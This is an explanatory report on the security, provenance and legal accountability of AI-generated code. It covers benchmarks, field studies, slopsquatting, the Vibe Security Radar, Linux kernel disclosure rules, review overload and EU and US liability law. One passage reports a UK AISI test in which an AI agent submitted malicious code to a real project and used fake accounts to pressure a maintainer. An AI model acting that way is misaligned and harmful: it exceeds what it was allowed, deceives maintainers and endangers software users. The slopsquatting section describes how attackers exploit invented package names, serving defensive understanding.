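Veracode described the 73% score as breaking a previous high of 68%, but Veracode (2025) had already reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini the previous November, so the best score rose by only one point in about a year. Veracode also has a commercial interest in concluding that generated code needs scanning. It argues that a mid-priced model with its scanner is safer than the best model without one. That may well be true, but a buyer would want someone else to test it.

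### Machine and human code in real projects

These tests examine a model's first answer. In a real project, people often edit the code, run it or reject it before it reaches users, so field studies can give quite different results.

Mao and colleagues took code whose comments credited an AI tool and compared it with human-written code of similar size, in the same language and repository. The human-written code predated the repository's first commit with an AI credit. They matched 36,855 functions and other small units, and 7,471 whole files. CodeQL, a scanner that looks for known patterns of error, raised 10.04 alerts per thousand lines of machine-generated code and 13.56 per thousand lines of human-written code. High-risk alerts were about equally common, at 0.514 and 0.52 per thousand lines.

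Much of the overall gap comes from alerts that have little to do with security. The two most common kinds concern values the program never uses and code it never runs. They made up 51.0% of the alerts for human code and 44.6% of the alerts for machine-generated code, and by a rough calculation they account for about 70% of the gap. High-risk alerts were more common in the machine-generated code for C, C#, JavaScript and Ruby, and less common for C++, Java and Python.

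Developers who credit a tool in a comment may also be more careful than those who don't, so the machine-generated sample could be better than average. The human code was older, which may have put it at a disadvantage if programming habits had improved since.

Kraishan instead compared pull requests, 33,596 from five coding agents and 4,027 from people, sent to popular repositories between December 2024 and July 2025. Kraishan searched the lines added in 8,933 of them for security smells, which are patterns that often accompany a flaw but don't prove there is one. At least one smell appeared in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's. Much of the difference came from passwords and keys written directly into the code, which appeared in 0.9% of the agents' pull requests and 2.2% of people's.

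The agents differed more from one another than from people as a group. Claude Code had the highest share of pull requests with a smell, 9.5%, but its median pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for people, so a typical one had far more code that could contain a smell. Within 90 days, projects reversed 6.1% of the changes by OpenAI's Codex agent, 14.5% of those by Devin and 11.5% of those by people. Projects can reverse changes for many reasons besides security.

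Neither comparison is an experiment, because people choose which tasks to give an agent. Khosravani and Mockus found that commits by Claude Code and two other agents came before a human bug fix only 0.33 to 0.56 times as often as chance would predict. They think the most likely reason is that developers give agents more maintenance work and bug fixes, not that agents write better code. Their data also lacked 15–46% of the later commits, so the commit just before a fix was often missing. Kraishan's comparison has a further weakness, because only 9,750 of the agents' pull requests came from the same repositories as the human ones.

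### An audit of vibe-coded applications

In vibe coding, a person describes a program to an agent and accepts what it builds, reading little or none of the code. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, looked for applications made this way with Claude Code or Lovable, a service for building applications from a description. They kept only projects that credited AI with the first commit, at least 90% of all commits and at least 90% of the lines of code. That left 9,041 projects, of which 984 were web applications open to the public. They audited a random sample of 200.

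Two coding agents audited each application twice, with different security instructions, and produced 11,150 reports. Many were duplicates, and combining them left 2,125 possible flaws. Another agent then checked whether an attacker could exploit each one, sending harmless requests to the live application when it could. Finally, two of the researchers reviewed the remaining flaws.

They confirmed 1,186 flaws, an average of about six per application. Flaws appeared in 91% of the applications, and nearly two thirds of the flaws were of high or critical severity. Many concerned access control, the rules for who may see or change what. Weak access control in one healthcare provider's application exposed a large amount of customer information.

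The audit had no comparison group of human-written applications, and a search this thorough would probably find flaws in many small ones. The result is good evidence that the audited applications were unsafe to put online, but it doesn't show that an amateur programmer would have done better. Many users of such services could not have built an application themselves, so their realistic alternative may have been to go without one.

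### Do agents copy the flaws around them?

A coding agent usually reads some of the existing code before adding to it, so that its work fits in. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether it also copies existing flaws. They gave an agent the same task in two or three versions of a repository that differed only in the security of the surrounding code.

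Their first experiment had 96 tasks, made from 24 descriptions of web applications in four programming frameworks. In each task, a model added a new application to a repository. One version of the repository already contained secure, unrelated applications ("neighbours"), another contained insecure ones, and a third contained none. The researchers then attacked the new application to check for flaws. For GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, insecure neighbours reduced the share of correct and secure applications by an average of 3.4% compared with having no neighbours, while secure neighbours increased it.

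The second experiment used 20 pairs of tasks from five real C and C++ projects. The researchers removed code from a place where the project had once had a memory-safety flaw, which lets a program read or write memory it shouldn't, and asked the agent to replace it. In one version of each task, similar code elsewhere in the project included safeguards, such as checking the size of its input, and in the other it did not. Across five agents, which now included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the average gap between the two versions was 35.4%. The effect was probably larger here because the existing code did nearly the same job as the missing code, which made it a natural template. The exact size of the gap may not hold elsewhere, because there were only 20 pairs, all from places with a known flaw.

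When the researchers asked the agents to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases, so a separate review after the agent has finished could catch many of these flaws, even if the same model does it. In 76.5% of cases, the agents' explanation for writing the code that way was that they had followed other code in the project.

Sun and colleagues compared each agent with itself in different surroundings, so their experiments show that insecure existing code causes agents to write less secure code. The experiments don't show whether people would copy less than agents do, and programmers also imitate the code around them. A team that fixes a flaw should look for similar code in the rest of the project, because an agent may use any unpatched copy as a model for new code.

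### How the method changes the figures

Prompts affect how many security flaws the code contains. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, agents copied more flaws when told to follow the existing style and fewer when told to be careful about security. Deng and colleagues found that prompts asking for an application ready for real use helped most, along with an agent set up with extra security measures, but neither eliminated the flaws. A test with no security instruction, like Veracode's, will therefore give a higher failure rate than a careful user would see.

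The choice of scanner and sample can matter more. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) started from the same 33,596 agent pull requests as Kraishan but examined only the 675 that concerned security. They reported that 15.4% of these introduced at least one possible flaw, compared with Kraishan's 2.9%. They also used Semgrep, a scanner with many more rules. Over a third of its 853 alerts were for a problem Kraishan didn't search for, inefficient regular expressions, which are search patterns that an attacker may be able to slow down enough to stop a program from responding.

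Scanners also raise false alarms. An early version of one of Kraishan's patterns, meant to catch unsafe file paths, matched ordinary import lines and inflated the count of that smell about 150-fold before Kraishan corrected it. In the audit of vibe-coded applications, checking ruled out 44% of the possible flaws that remained after the team had removed duplicates. Scanners miss flaws too, particularly where a program lacks a check it should have, since there may be no suspicious line to find.

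Even an accurate failure rate is hard to interpret without a human baseline. If models fail 38% of Veracode's tasks, they are worse than programmers who would fail 25% but better than programmers who would fail 50%. Models passed only 31% of Veracode's Java tasks in October, by far the worst result for any language, yet Mao and colleagues found fewer high-risk alerts in machine-generated Java than in human-written Java. Veracode's Java tasks may therefore be hard for human programmers too.

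Popular accounts often overlook these distinctions. The AI Downside's *How Secure Is the Code Your AI Writes?* (2026) groups the Pearce, Stanford and Veracode results together as finding that 40–45% of generated code is vulnerable. But the Stanford experiment compared two groups of people, so its main result isn't a failure rate for generated code.

### Invented package names

Language models sometimes generate instructions to install a package that doesn't exist. If an attacker registers that name, anyone who then follows the instructions installs the attacker's package. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

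In *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues measured how often models recommend packages that do not exist. They had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code and compared the recommended packages with lists of real ones. About 19.7% of the recommendations were for nonexistent packages, with 205,474 different names among them. The average rate was at least 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. These models are now old, and current ones may do much better.

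An attacker needs to guess a name that a model will invent again for somebody else. The researchers therefore took prompts that had produced invented names and ran each one ten more times. In 43% of cases, the model repeated the name all ten times. An attacker could collect such names by asking a popular model ordinary programming questions, then register the ones that came up most often.

Bar Lanyado, a security researcher, showed that people do install packages whose names language models have made up. He found that models often recommended huggingface-cli, although no package existed under that name, and in late 2023 he registered an empty one. It had more than 30,000 downloads in about three months. A project by the Chinese company Alibaba included the false name in its installation instructions, so people who had never asked a model could also have installed it.

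A coding agent can check that a package exists before installing it, but this no longer helps once an attacker registers a name the model invented. The package then looks real and may even have valid build provenance linking it to the attacker's repository. It is better to check for a release from before the model suggested the package, other projects that depend on it, and a link from the official site of the software it supposedly belongs to. People rarely invent package names, so knowing that a model proposed a new dependency gives a reviewer a good reason to make these checks.

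### How the Vibe Security Radar traces a flaw

Laboratory tests and scanners count possible flaws. The Vibe Security Radar, a project of Georgia Tech's Systems Software & Security Lab, instead starts with publicly reported flaws and checks their history for the use of an AI tool.

As an invented example, suppose Dev asks a coding agent to let users download their uploaded files. The agent writes a line that opens `"uploads/" + name`, and its commit has a trailer naming the tool. Months later, someone notices that an attacker can ask for a file called `../passwords` and get a file from outside the folder. Dev fixes the line, and the flaw gets a CVE entry. The Radar would trace it as follows:

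1. **Find the fix.** The Radar downloads public security advisories in bulk and follows their links to the commit that fixed each flaw. If there is no link, it searches GitHub for commits that mention the CVE number.
2. **Find the relevant change.** It copies the repository and compares the code before and after the fix. A language model picks out the files that matter for security, so that an unrelated change in the same commit doesn't mislead the search.
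3. **Trace the old lines.** The command `git blame` gives the commit that last changed each line. Running it on the lines that Dev's fix replaced should lead to the agent's commit.
4. **Look for an AI tool.** The Radar checks that commit for co-author trailers, the email addresses of known bots and phrases that particular tools add to messages. It ignores automated accounts such as Dependabot.
5. **Check the cause.** A language model first works out from the fix what the flaw was. It then decides whether the commit with the AI label introduced it, and the Radar drops cases where the answer is no.

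Many projects squash a pull request when they accept it, combining its commits into one. This can lose the original trailers, so the Radar retrieves the separate commits from GitHub, according to Georgia Tech SSLab's description of the project.

The third step is the weakest. If Chloe had reformatted Dev's line before the fix, `git blame` would lead to her commit instead of the agent's. If the agent's code had lacked a check on who was requesting the file, the fix might only add new lines, leaving no old ones to trace. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) calls this kind of automatic tracing unreliable and says that using an agent narrows the problem but doesn't solve it.

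If the trace leads to the wrong commit, the last step can catch the mistake only if that commit has an AI label. Otherwise the Radar never checks the right commit. The trailer also wouldn't show whether Dev or the agent had written the faulty line.

### What the Radar's counts can show

Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* found six cases in January 2026, 15 in February and 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. With about 18 from 2025, that made 74, of which 14 were critical and 25 high-risk, according to Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes*. The Radar's dashboard shows a total of 78, but its coverage ends on 24 March 2026. The lab does not appear to have published later monthly counts.

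The almost sixfold rise in the count over two months doesn't measure how much more dangerous machine-generated code became, because more people were using agents and the number of published advisories was also growing quickly. Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Agents on the Patch Path*, counted 10,492 reviewed advisories on GitHub from January to late September 2026, compared with no more than 3,693 in any of the three previous years. The count is also small enough that a single project can have a large effect on it. Five of the ten recent cases the dashboard lists are from OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant.

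Most machine-generated code carries no trace that the Radar can detect. When Dev accepts a suggestion from Copilot, for example, his commit looks the same as if he had written the line himself. Other tools add labels, but some developers remove them. OpenClaw had more than 300 advisories and appeared to be largely vibe-coded, but the team could confirm that an AI tool was involved in only about 20 of them. From projects like this, Hanqing Zhao, who founded the Radar, estimates that the true number of cases is five to ten times the Radar's count, or roughly 400 to 700. This is an informed guess, because nobody knows how typical OpenClaw is.

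ThreatCluster's *AI Code Tools Linked to Increased Vulnerabilities in Software* reports that the 74 cases came from 43,849 advisories. The Radar could not trace most advisories, because the dashboard gives a fix for only 24% of those it has scanned, so these figures do not show that AI tools cause only 0.2% of flaws. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Zhao says that the count is a lower bound, not a ratio, and that the other cases were not necessarily human-written. Some of the 74 may be errors, but the Radar almost certainly misses more cases than it wrongly includes.

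The count can't rank tools either. ThreatCluster reports that Claude Code was behind 27 of the 35 cases in March. Zhao attributes its high numbers mostly to the fact that it "always leaves a signature". "Always" is slightly too strong, because *Agent or Human?* (2026) explains that signatures depend on a tool's settings, but Claude Code does label its work far more often than inline suggestions do. An invented example shows how much this could distort a ranking:

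| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Flaws introduced | 20 | 60 |
| Commits with a label | 90% | 5% |
| Flaws the Radar would be expected to find | 18 | 3 |

Tool B appears six times as safe even though it introduces three times as many flaws. Even with perfect labels, a fair ranking would need the number and size of each tool's commits and the kind of work involved. A tool that people use to write login systems has more chances to introduce a serious flaw than one they use to write tests.

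The same bias appears when researchers look at who repairs flaws. Segal and colleagues found 448 advisories that linked to a commit crediting an AI agent, usually as part of the fix, and Claude was again the most common. The most openly labelled tool would look the most dangerous if researchers counted only flaws, and the most helpful if they counted only fixes. Some tools introduce and fix flaws in the same project. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) describes a case where Copilot introduced a flaw that could let attackers run their own commands, and a later commit made with Copilot's help removed it.

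### Should origin affect review?

An attacker can exploit a flaw equally well whether a person or a model wrote it, which is a good argument for testing all code alike. The field studies support this, since high-risk alerts were about equally common in machine-generated and human-written code. Labels are also too incomplete to rely on. A project that strictly reviewed only commits with an AI label would miss the code Dev accepted from inline suggestions. Contributors might also start removing labels to get their changes accepted faster, leaving the project with less information than before.

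But reviewers don't have time to examine everything closely, and Rashidi argues that knowing the code's origin can help them decide where to look. Vonk worries that as models stop making familiar mistakes, reviewers will become less alert to the harder ones. A reviewer who knows that a model wrote a change can concentrate on tracing user input through the program, which models still do badly. Researchers at Georgia Tech also recommend particular care with input and authentication.

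This advice would also improve reviews of human code, since people forget these checks too. But models differ from human programmers in that millions of developers use the same few, and Zhao argues that the same bugs will therefore appear in many unrelated projects. An attacker who finds one can search thousands of repositories for it. If commits recorded the model and its version, defenders could search for the same mistake in the code most likely to contain it, and the model's developer could try to correct it in the next version.

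Such a record would also make it possible to compare tools properly, provided that people labelled sound commits as well as flawed ones. Khosravani and Mockus argue for a standard way of crediting AI tools in commits, because people who use the code otherwise cannot reliably tell whether a machine wrote it. Kraishan's results suggest that "AI-generated" would be too broad a label, since the agents differed so much.

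The sensible policy is to set the same minimum tests for all code and use its origin only as a reason to add more. A project should not skip a test because a trusted person or a high-scoring model wrote the change. Other facts may be more useful to a reviewer than the origin, including the size of the change and whether similar code nearby has flaws. It also matters whether anyone has read the code. The trailer on Dev's commit records that a model helped write the function, but not whether Dev read it before accepting it.

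## Who answers for code that no person wrote?

Many open-source projects ask contributors to vouch for the code they submit. They usually use the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO), a short statement about where a contribution came from and the contributor's right to submit it. Contributors agree to it by adding a "Signed-off-by" line with their name and email address. The Linux Foundation's *Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO)* explains that this line typically goes in the same email or commit message as the code.

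### Why Linux adopted the certificate

The SCO Group, which sold versions of the Unix operating system, sued IBM for $1 billion in March 2003, alleging that IBM had put SCO's Unix technology into Linux. SCO then sent warning letters to about 1,500 large companies, and in 2004 it sued two firms over their use of Linux or Unix. A company that only ran Linux could therefore face a claim over code that someone else had contributed years before.

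SCO showed samples of supposedly copied code in August 2003, and programmers soon traced them. One matched old Unix code that SCO had released under a permissive licence in 2002, when it was called Caldera. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote in May 2004 that refuting SCO's claims had required searching mailing-list archives from 1992. He proposed that everyone who wrote or passed on a change should sign it off, so that the code's history would show how each change had reached him.

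The certificate did not affect the outcome of SCO's claims. A jury found in 2010 that another company, Novell, owned the Unix copyrights, and IBM paid SCO's bankruptcy estate $14.25 million in 2021 to settle the remaining claims.

Nobody checks a sign-off when a contributor makes it. The sign-off gives the project someone to ask if a dispute arises, and some evidence that the project acted in good faith. It doesn't make copied code lawful, so Ana could still object to a copy of her function that Dev had signed off.

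### Signing off a model's output

A contributor certifies clause (a), (b) or (c), and also accepts clause (d). OfflineIMAP's *Developer's Certificate of Origin* gives the wording of the first three, and all but (d) are awkward for Dev's generated function:

| Clause | What the contributor certifies | The difficulty for Dev |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | They created at least part of the contribution and have the right to submit it under the project's licence | If he only wrote a prompt, he may not have created any of the code. If the code copies Ana's and the project uses the MIT licence, he has no right to submit it |
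| (b) | It is based on earlier work that, to the best of their knowledge, has a suitable open-source licence, and that licence lets them submit it | He doesn't know what earlier work it is based on, if any |
| (c) | Another person who certified it gave it to them directly, and they have not changed it | A model isn't a person and can't certify anything |
| (d) | The project may keep and redistribute a public record of the contribution and the sign-off | None |

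The words "to the best of my knowledge" make clause (b) easier to sign but nearly worthless here. Dev can truthfully say he knows of no licensing problem because he doesn't know where the code came from. Clause (a) has no such qualification, so he would be stating as fact that he has the right to submit the code.

Red Hat, which sells Linux to businesses, has argued that nobody ever understood the certificate to mean that a person had creatively written every line. This is convincing on authorship, because clause (a) accepts partial creation and programmers have long signed off files that ordinary tools generated from templates. It is less convincing on the right to submit, because a template has a known author and licence, whereas a model may reproduce code that belongs to someone else. Distinctive copies seem uncommon in everyday suggestions, so a contributor who signs off generated code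 will usually be right, but will have little reason to be confident. Searching for matching public code before signing off would give the contributor more reason.

### What six projects decided

Some projects responded by refusing generated code, and others by making a person responsible for it:

| Project | Rule as adopted |
|---|---|
| Gentoo, a version of Linux (April 2024) | Forbids contributions created with the help of AI language tools |
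| NetBSD, an operating system (May 2024) | Presumes that generated code is "tainted" and requires written approval from its core team |
| QEMU, which emulates one kind of computer on another (June 2025) | Declines contributions believed to include or derive from generated content |
| Fedora, a version of Linux (October 2025) | Allows AI tools, holds the contributor accountable, and requires disclosure if a significant part comes unchanged from a tool |
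| LLVM, a set of tools for building compilers (January 2026) | Allows AI tools if the contributor reads all the output first, can answer questions about it and labels substantial use |
| The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system (April 2026) | Allows AI tools if a person reviews the code, signs it off and takes full responsibility, at first with a label |

The bans are narrower than they sound. Gentoo's ban does not cover the software Gentoo packages from elsewhere, so its users can still receive machine-generated code. QEMU's developers could use a model for research or debugging as long as none of its output went into their patches.

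Posch (2026) writes in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* that most open-source projects have banned or heavily restricted contributions made with AI. Posch gives no count, and Fedora, LLVM and the Linux kernel are large exceptions.

The main reason QEMU's policy gives is that contributors can't credibly certify model output while its copyright and licence status is unsettled. A copied GPL function would be a bigger problem for NetBSD than for QEMU, because NetBSD publishes its own code under a permissive licence and the function could impose conditions that its users don't expect. QEMU is already under the GPL, so copied GPL code would be less likely to surprise anyone there, though it might have an incompatible version of the licence or lack the original notices.

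Gentoo also objected to the quality of generated code and to the ethics of AI companies, including their energy use. Studies of real projects have found mostly small differences in security between machine-generated and human-written code, which weakens the quality objection to contributions that someone has checked. The ethical objection doesn't depend on the code, so testing and disclosure can't resolve it.

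LLVM's rules are mainly about reviewers' time. A contributor can generate a change in a minute that takes a volunteer an hour to review, and the project loses if the change isn't worth that hour. LLVM therefore does not let agents submit changes or comments without a person's approval. It also keeps AI tools away from easy tasks set aside for newcomers, because maintainers spend time on those tasks partly to train people. The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* also says that maintainers "waste too much time" on unverified reports and untested fixes. It tells an AI assistant to try to reproduce any bug that isn't trivial, to test its fix, and never to send anything itself.

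A ban on machine-generated code lets a maintainer close an obviously generated pull request without arguing about it, and it deters people who would rather not lie. The usual objection is that nobody can enforce it. If a contributor denies using a model, a maintainer who suspects otherwise has no proof, and a history without AI labels would look the same whether contributors obeyed the ban or hid what they did. A ban also gives little legal protection, since infringement does not depend on whether the project knew about the copying.

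### How the Linux kernel gave up its label

The Linux kernel's maintainers agreed at a meeting in late 2025 that a person had to be accountable for every patch and that contributors should disclose the tools they used, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). Under the resulting rules, contributors were to add an "Assisted-by" trailer with the tool's name and the model's version.

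In a July message to the developers' mailing list, Jonathan Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, recalled two reasons for naming the model. If a court ruled against a model's developer, or a model turned out to favour a particular kind of security flaw, the project could find the commits that might be affected. He could not say whether either use would ever matter.

Other developers thought the label mostly gave free advertising to proprietary software companies. Corbet circulated a patch by Christian Brauner that shortened it to "Assisted-by: LLM", and the kernel adopted this wording. The shorter label could not connect a commit to a particular model, so it no longer supported either of the uses Corbet had described. Konstantin Ryabitsev suggested recording what the model had done, such as design, code or tests, which would probably help a reviewer more than the model's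 name.

Jeff Layton proposed in July to remove the requirement because, he argued, too few people followed it and its purpose was unclear. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, replied that he wanted the label so that he could review a patch accordingly, and that it was already useful in his parts of the kernel. Boris Burkov asked how much help from a model should require a label, which the rule did not specify. Another developer pointed out that disclosure penalised honest people and gave others a reason to keep quiet. The reply was that a contributor caught hiding a model's help would lose the maintainers' trust.

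Evidence on compliance came in October, when Sasha Levin made a new proposal to drop the label. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that about 10% of the 18,533 commits in Linux 7.3 had it. Developers believed AI use was much wider, though nobody had measured it. Many contributors did not know about the rule, some left the label out deliberately, and at least one maintainer had been deleting it from patches. Kroah-Hartman now supported removing it. Laurent Pinchart still wanted clear expectations, even if some people would ignore them. Torvalds objected to restricting particular tools and said that what mattered was whether developers understood their code.

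By early November the Linux kernel documentation no longer included the requirement. According to a report quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), maintainers still want to know how a patch was made, but contributors should explain it in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. That email isn't part of the commit history, so unless the commit links to it, anyone who later needs the information may have to search the mailing-list archives, as Torvalds did during the SCO dispute.

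LPAR complains that nobody will now be able to tell easily whether a model introduced a serious defect. That was already true of most commits, because a missing label meant so little. But the roughly 1,850 labels in Linux 7.3 were probably accurate, and a project that wants to study how such code ages will have fewer labels to work with.

### When output outruns review

The kernel's remaining safeguard is human review, which only works if people have time to read what they sign. Linux 7.4 had a record 19,671 commits in its merge window, the period when maintainers accept changes for the next release, according to Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026). Without reliable labels, nobody can say how much of the increase came from AI, despite the headline. Posch reports that the kernel's developers now also use several language models to review patches.

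The best figures on review come from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of a software firm whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The firm reached its target after about ten months, and by then it had labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

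That share is far higher than the kernel's 10%, but the two are not directly comparable. The firm encouraged AI and paid for it, so its engineers probably used it more. They also had no reason to fear that a label would get their work rejected. The researchers did not know exactly how the firm applied its labels.

The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Combining these figures gives a rough picture of what happened for every 100 pull requests the firm had handled before:

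| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and commented | 39 | about 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | about 145 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | about 100 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People therefore commented on more changes than before, but the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. Automated reviewers checked about 84% of all pull requests by the end, up from 19%.

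Despite this, the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same repository than a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that both measures miss many defects and do not show how easy the code will be to maintain. Security flaws can also go unnoticed for years, much longer than the study could follow this code.

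Reviewers still scrutinised AI-authored changes. These drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a decision than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. The firm's problem was that it had too few reviewers for the volume of changes.

A rule that names a responsible person doesn't add reviewers. Suppose Dev can carefully read 300 lines of code an hour and his agent writes 3,000 lines a day. Reading them all would take ten hours, so he will skim or submit less. If his employer counts finished pull requests, he will probably skim. He will still have signed for every line, and if one of them causes harm, the record will name him, not the manager who set the target.

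The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". Such a person absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Dev has more control than many such people because he can refuse to submit code he hasn't read, but that only helps if he can refuse without losing his job.

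He and colleagues recommend that organisations set targets for the coverage and depth of review, and decide in advance which changes can skip human review. That would record the decision as the company's own. An open-source project can't direct its contributors this way, but it can limit how many unreviewed changes each contributor has open at once.

### Fake contributors in a UK test

Even when code has a named contributor, that person may not exist. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing AI agents on a cybersecurity task. The agents had internet access, and some safety filters were off. An agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to press a maintainer to accept it. A human maintainer refused, and AISI's *Incident Report* says its investigations found no resulting real-world harm.

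None of the account names identified anyone who could answer for the code. The organisation running the agent was responsible for it, but the maintainer could not have learned that from the pull request. The person or group behind the xz backdoor also used an account with an ordinary name and a good record built up over years. A project that relies on sign-offs therefore needs other evidence that the signer is real, such as word from colleagues who have met the person or an employer's confirmation of the account. Such checks make it harder for new volunteers to join, so they are best suited to people who can approve changes or publish releases.

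### What licences disclaim

If Dev's function injures somebody or destroys their data, open-source licences offer that person little help. Software under the MIT licence comes "as is", without any warranty, and with a disclaimer of its authors' liability for claims or damages. The GPL has similar terms, which apply as far as the law allows. Few people would give code away if a stranger could sue them over a bug.

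AI vendors' terms also commonly disclaim warranties and leave customers to check that the output is correct. Vendors' indemnities for copyright claims do not usually cover the cost of a bug. Dev's employer may disclaim liability to its own customers, so each supplier can pass the risk on until it reaches the user.

Disclaimers work mainly between people who have a licence or contract with each other, so they may not bind a passer-by injured by a faulty machine. Many countries also restrict disclaimers in consumer sales or for deliberate harm. Two new EU laws go further and make the company that sells the product responsible for it.

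### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software that can connect to other devices or networks. It places most of the duties on the manufacturer, meaning whoever develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name. If Dev's employer sells a program in the EU, the employer is the manufacturer of the whole program, including the parts a model wrote.

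The reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, even to products already on the market. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. It must send a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. Similar deadlines apply to severe security incidents. A manufacturer can report an exploited flaw without knowing who wrote the faulty code, but it will find other copies of that code faster if it has kept a record of where the code came from.

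Most of the other duties begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to design products securely and fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period, normally at least five years. They will also need a machine-readable software bill of materials, although they don't have to publish it. It must cover at least the product's top-level dependencies, meaning the packages the product uses directly, so a list that met this minimum could leave out Ana's function. In late 2025 the European Commission proposed a single portal for incident reports under several EU laws, but did not propose changing the act's dates.

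Manufacturers must also take care when they choose third-party components, including open-source ones. It is unclear whether a function generated by a coding model counts as such a component or as the manufacturer's own work. This may not matter much, because the manufacturer must secure the whole product either way. Fines for breaching the main requirements can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

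Open-source developers worried that early drafts of the act would make them manufacturers if they published free code. The final version covers open-source software only if someone supplies it as part of a commercial activity, so Ana has no duties for a function she gives away. The act also doesn't cover people who contribute to a project that somebody else is responsible for. Lighter rules apply to "stewards", organisations such as foundations that provide lasting support for open-source software intended for commercial use. Stewards must have a security policy, cooperate with authorities and meet some reporting duties, but they can't be fined under the act.

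### Liability for defective software in the EU

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces a directive from 1985 and states expressly that software is a product. An injured person has to prove the defect, the harm and the causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

Ana's function treats "90" with no unit as minutes. Suppose Dev's employer puts a generated copy of it in an infusion pump, a device that gives a patient a drug over a set time, and a nurse enters "90" to mean seconds. The pump runs for 90 minutes instead of 90 seconds and harms the patient. If a court finds the pump defective, the employer is liable whether Ana, Dev or a model wrote the function. A contract or licence can't exclude that liability. Ana isn't liable under the directive if she published the code outside any commercial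 activity. The directive's introductory text also says that source code alone isn't a product.

The AI company's liability is less clear. Its model is a product too, but the pump contains the model's output, not the model. The patient might argue that the output is a defective component made by the AI company. The AI company could answer that it supplied a tool, and that Dev's employer made the component by choosing to use the code. No court has yet decided this under the new directive. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability that might have made some claims over AI systems easier.

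Provenance could be important evidence. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant documents once the claimant has shown a plausible case, and it presumes the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. Records of who reviewed and tested the function could help the employer answer the claim, or could show that nobody had read the function.

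Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data. They can't claim for property they use solely for work, or for data they use for work, even if they also use it privately. A business that loses money because a program fails has to rely on its contract. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there generally can't rely on the directive against a private company.

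### How US law differs

The United States has no general law like the Cyber Resilience Act, and product liability is mostly state law. The result might be similar for the infusion pump, because it is plainly a product and its maker can be strictly liable for injuries in most states. The difference is greater for software sold on its own, because American courts have often been reluctant to treat software as a product, although that is changing. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot app to proceed.

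Contracts usually govern purely financial losses, and US courts generally enforce clear disclaimers between businesses. In 2023, the Biden administration proposed making software companies liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions, but Congress has not passed such a law.

Whether a company must keep records depends on its industry and its buyers. Since 2023, companies seeking approval for an internet-capable medical device have had to give the Food and Drug Administration a software bill of materials, so the pump's maker would need one in the United States too. In January 2026 the White House budget office stopped requiring government suppliers to attest to secure development practices and left each agency to decide what to ask for. A company that sells an ordinary business program may therefore have to list the program's components for one customer but not for another.

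## Can a piece of code be matched to its source?

If nobody recorded where Dev's function came from, someone may still be able to find the source by searching for similar code. Comparing digests of whole files would find only identical files, and Dev's function is a small part of a larger file. The search therefore needs a method that detects a copied passage wherever it appears.

### How winnowing works

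Teachers have had such a method for decades. MOSS (Measure Of Software Similarity), a free service that Alex Aiken developed in 1994, compares students' programs and highlights the passages they share. An index of every passage would be much larger than the programs themselves, so MOSS keeps only a small selection of numbers for each file, called fingerprints. Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken (2003), in *Winnowing*, describe how to choose them:

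1. **Normalise the text.** Remove differences that don't matter, such as spaces and capital letters. For code, this step can also replace every variable name with the same symbol.
2. **Hash every run of k characters.** A hash is a number calculated from a piece of text, so identical runs always give the same number.
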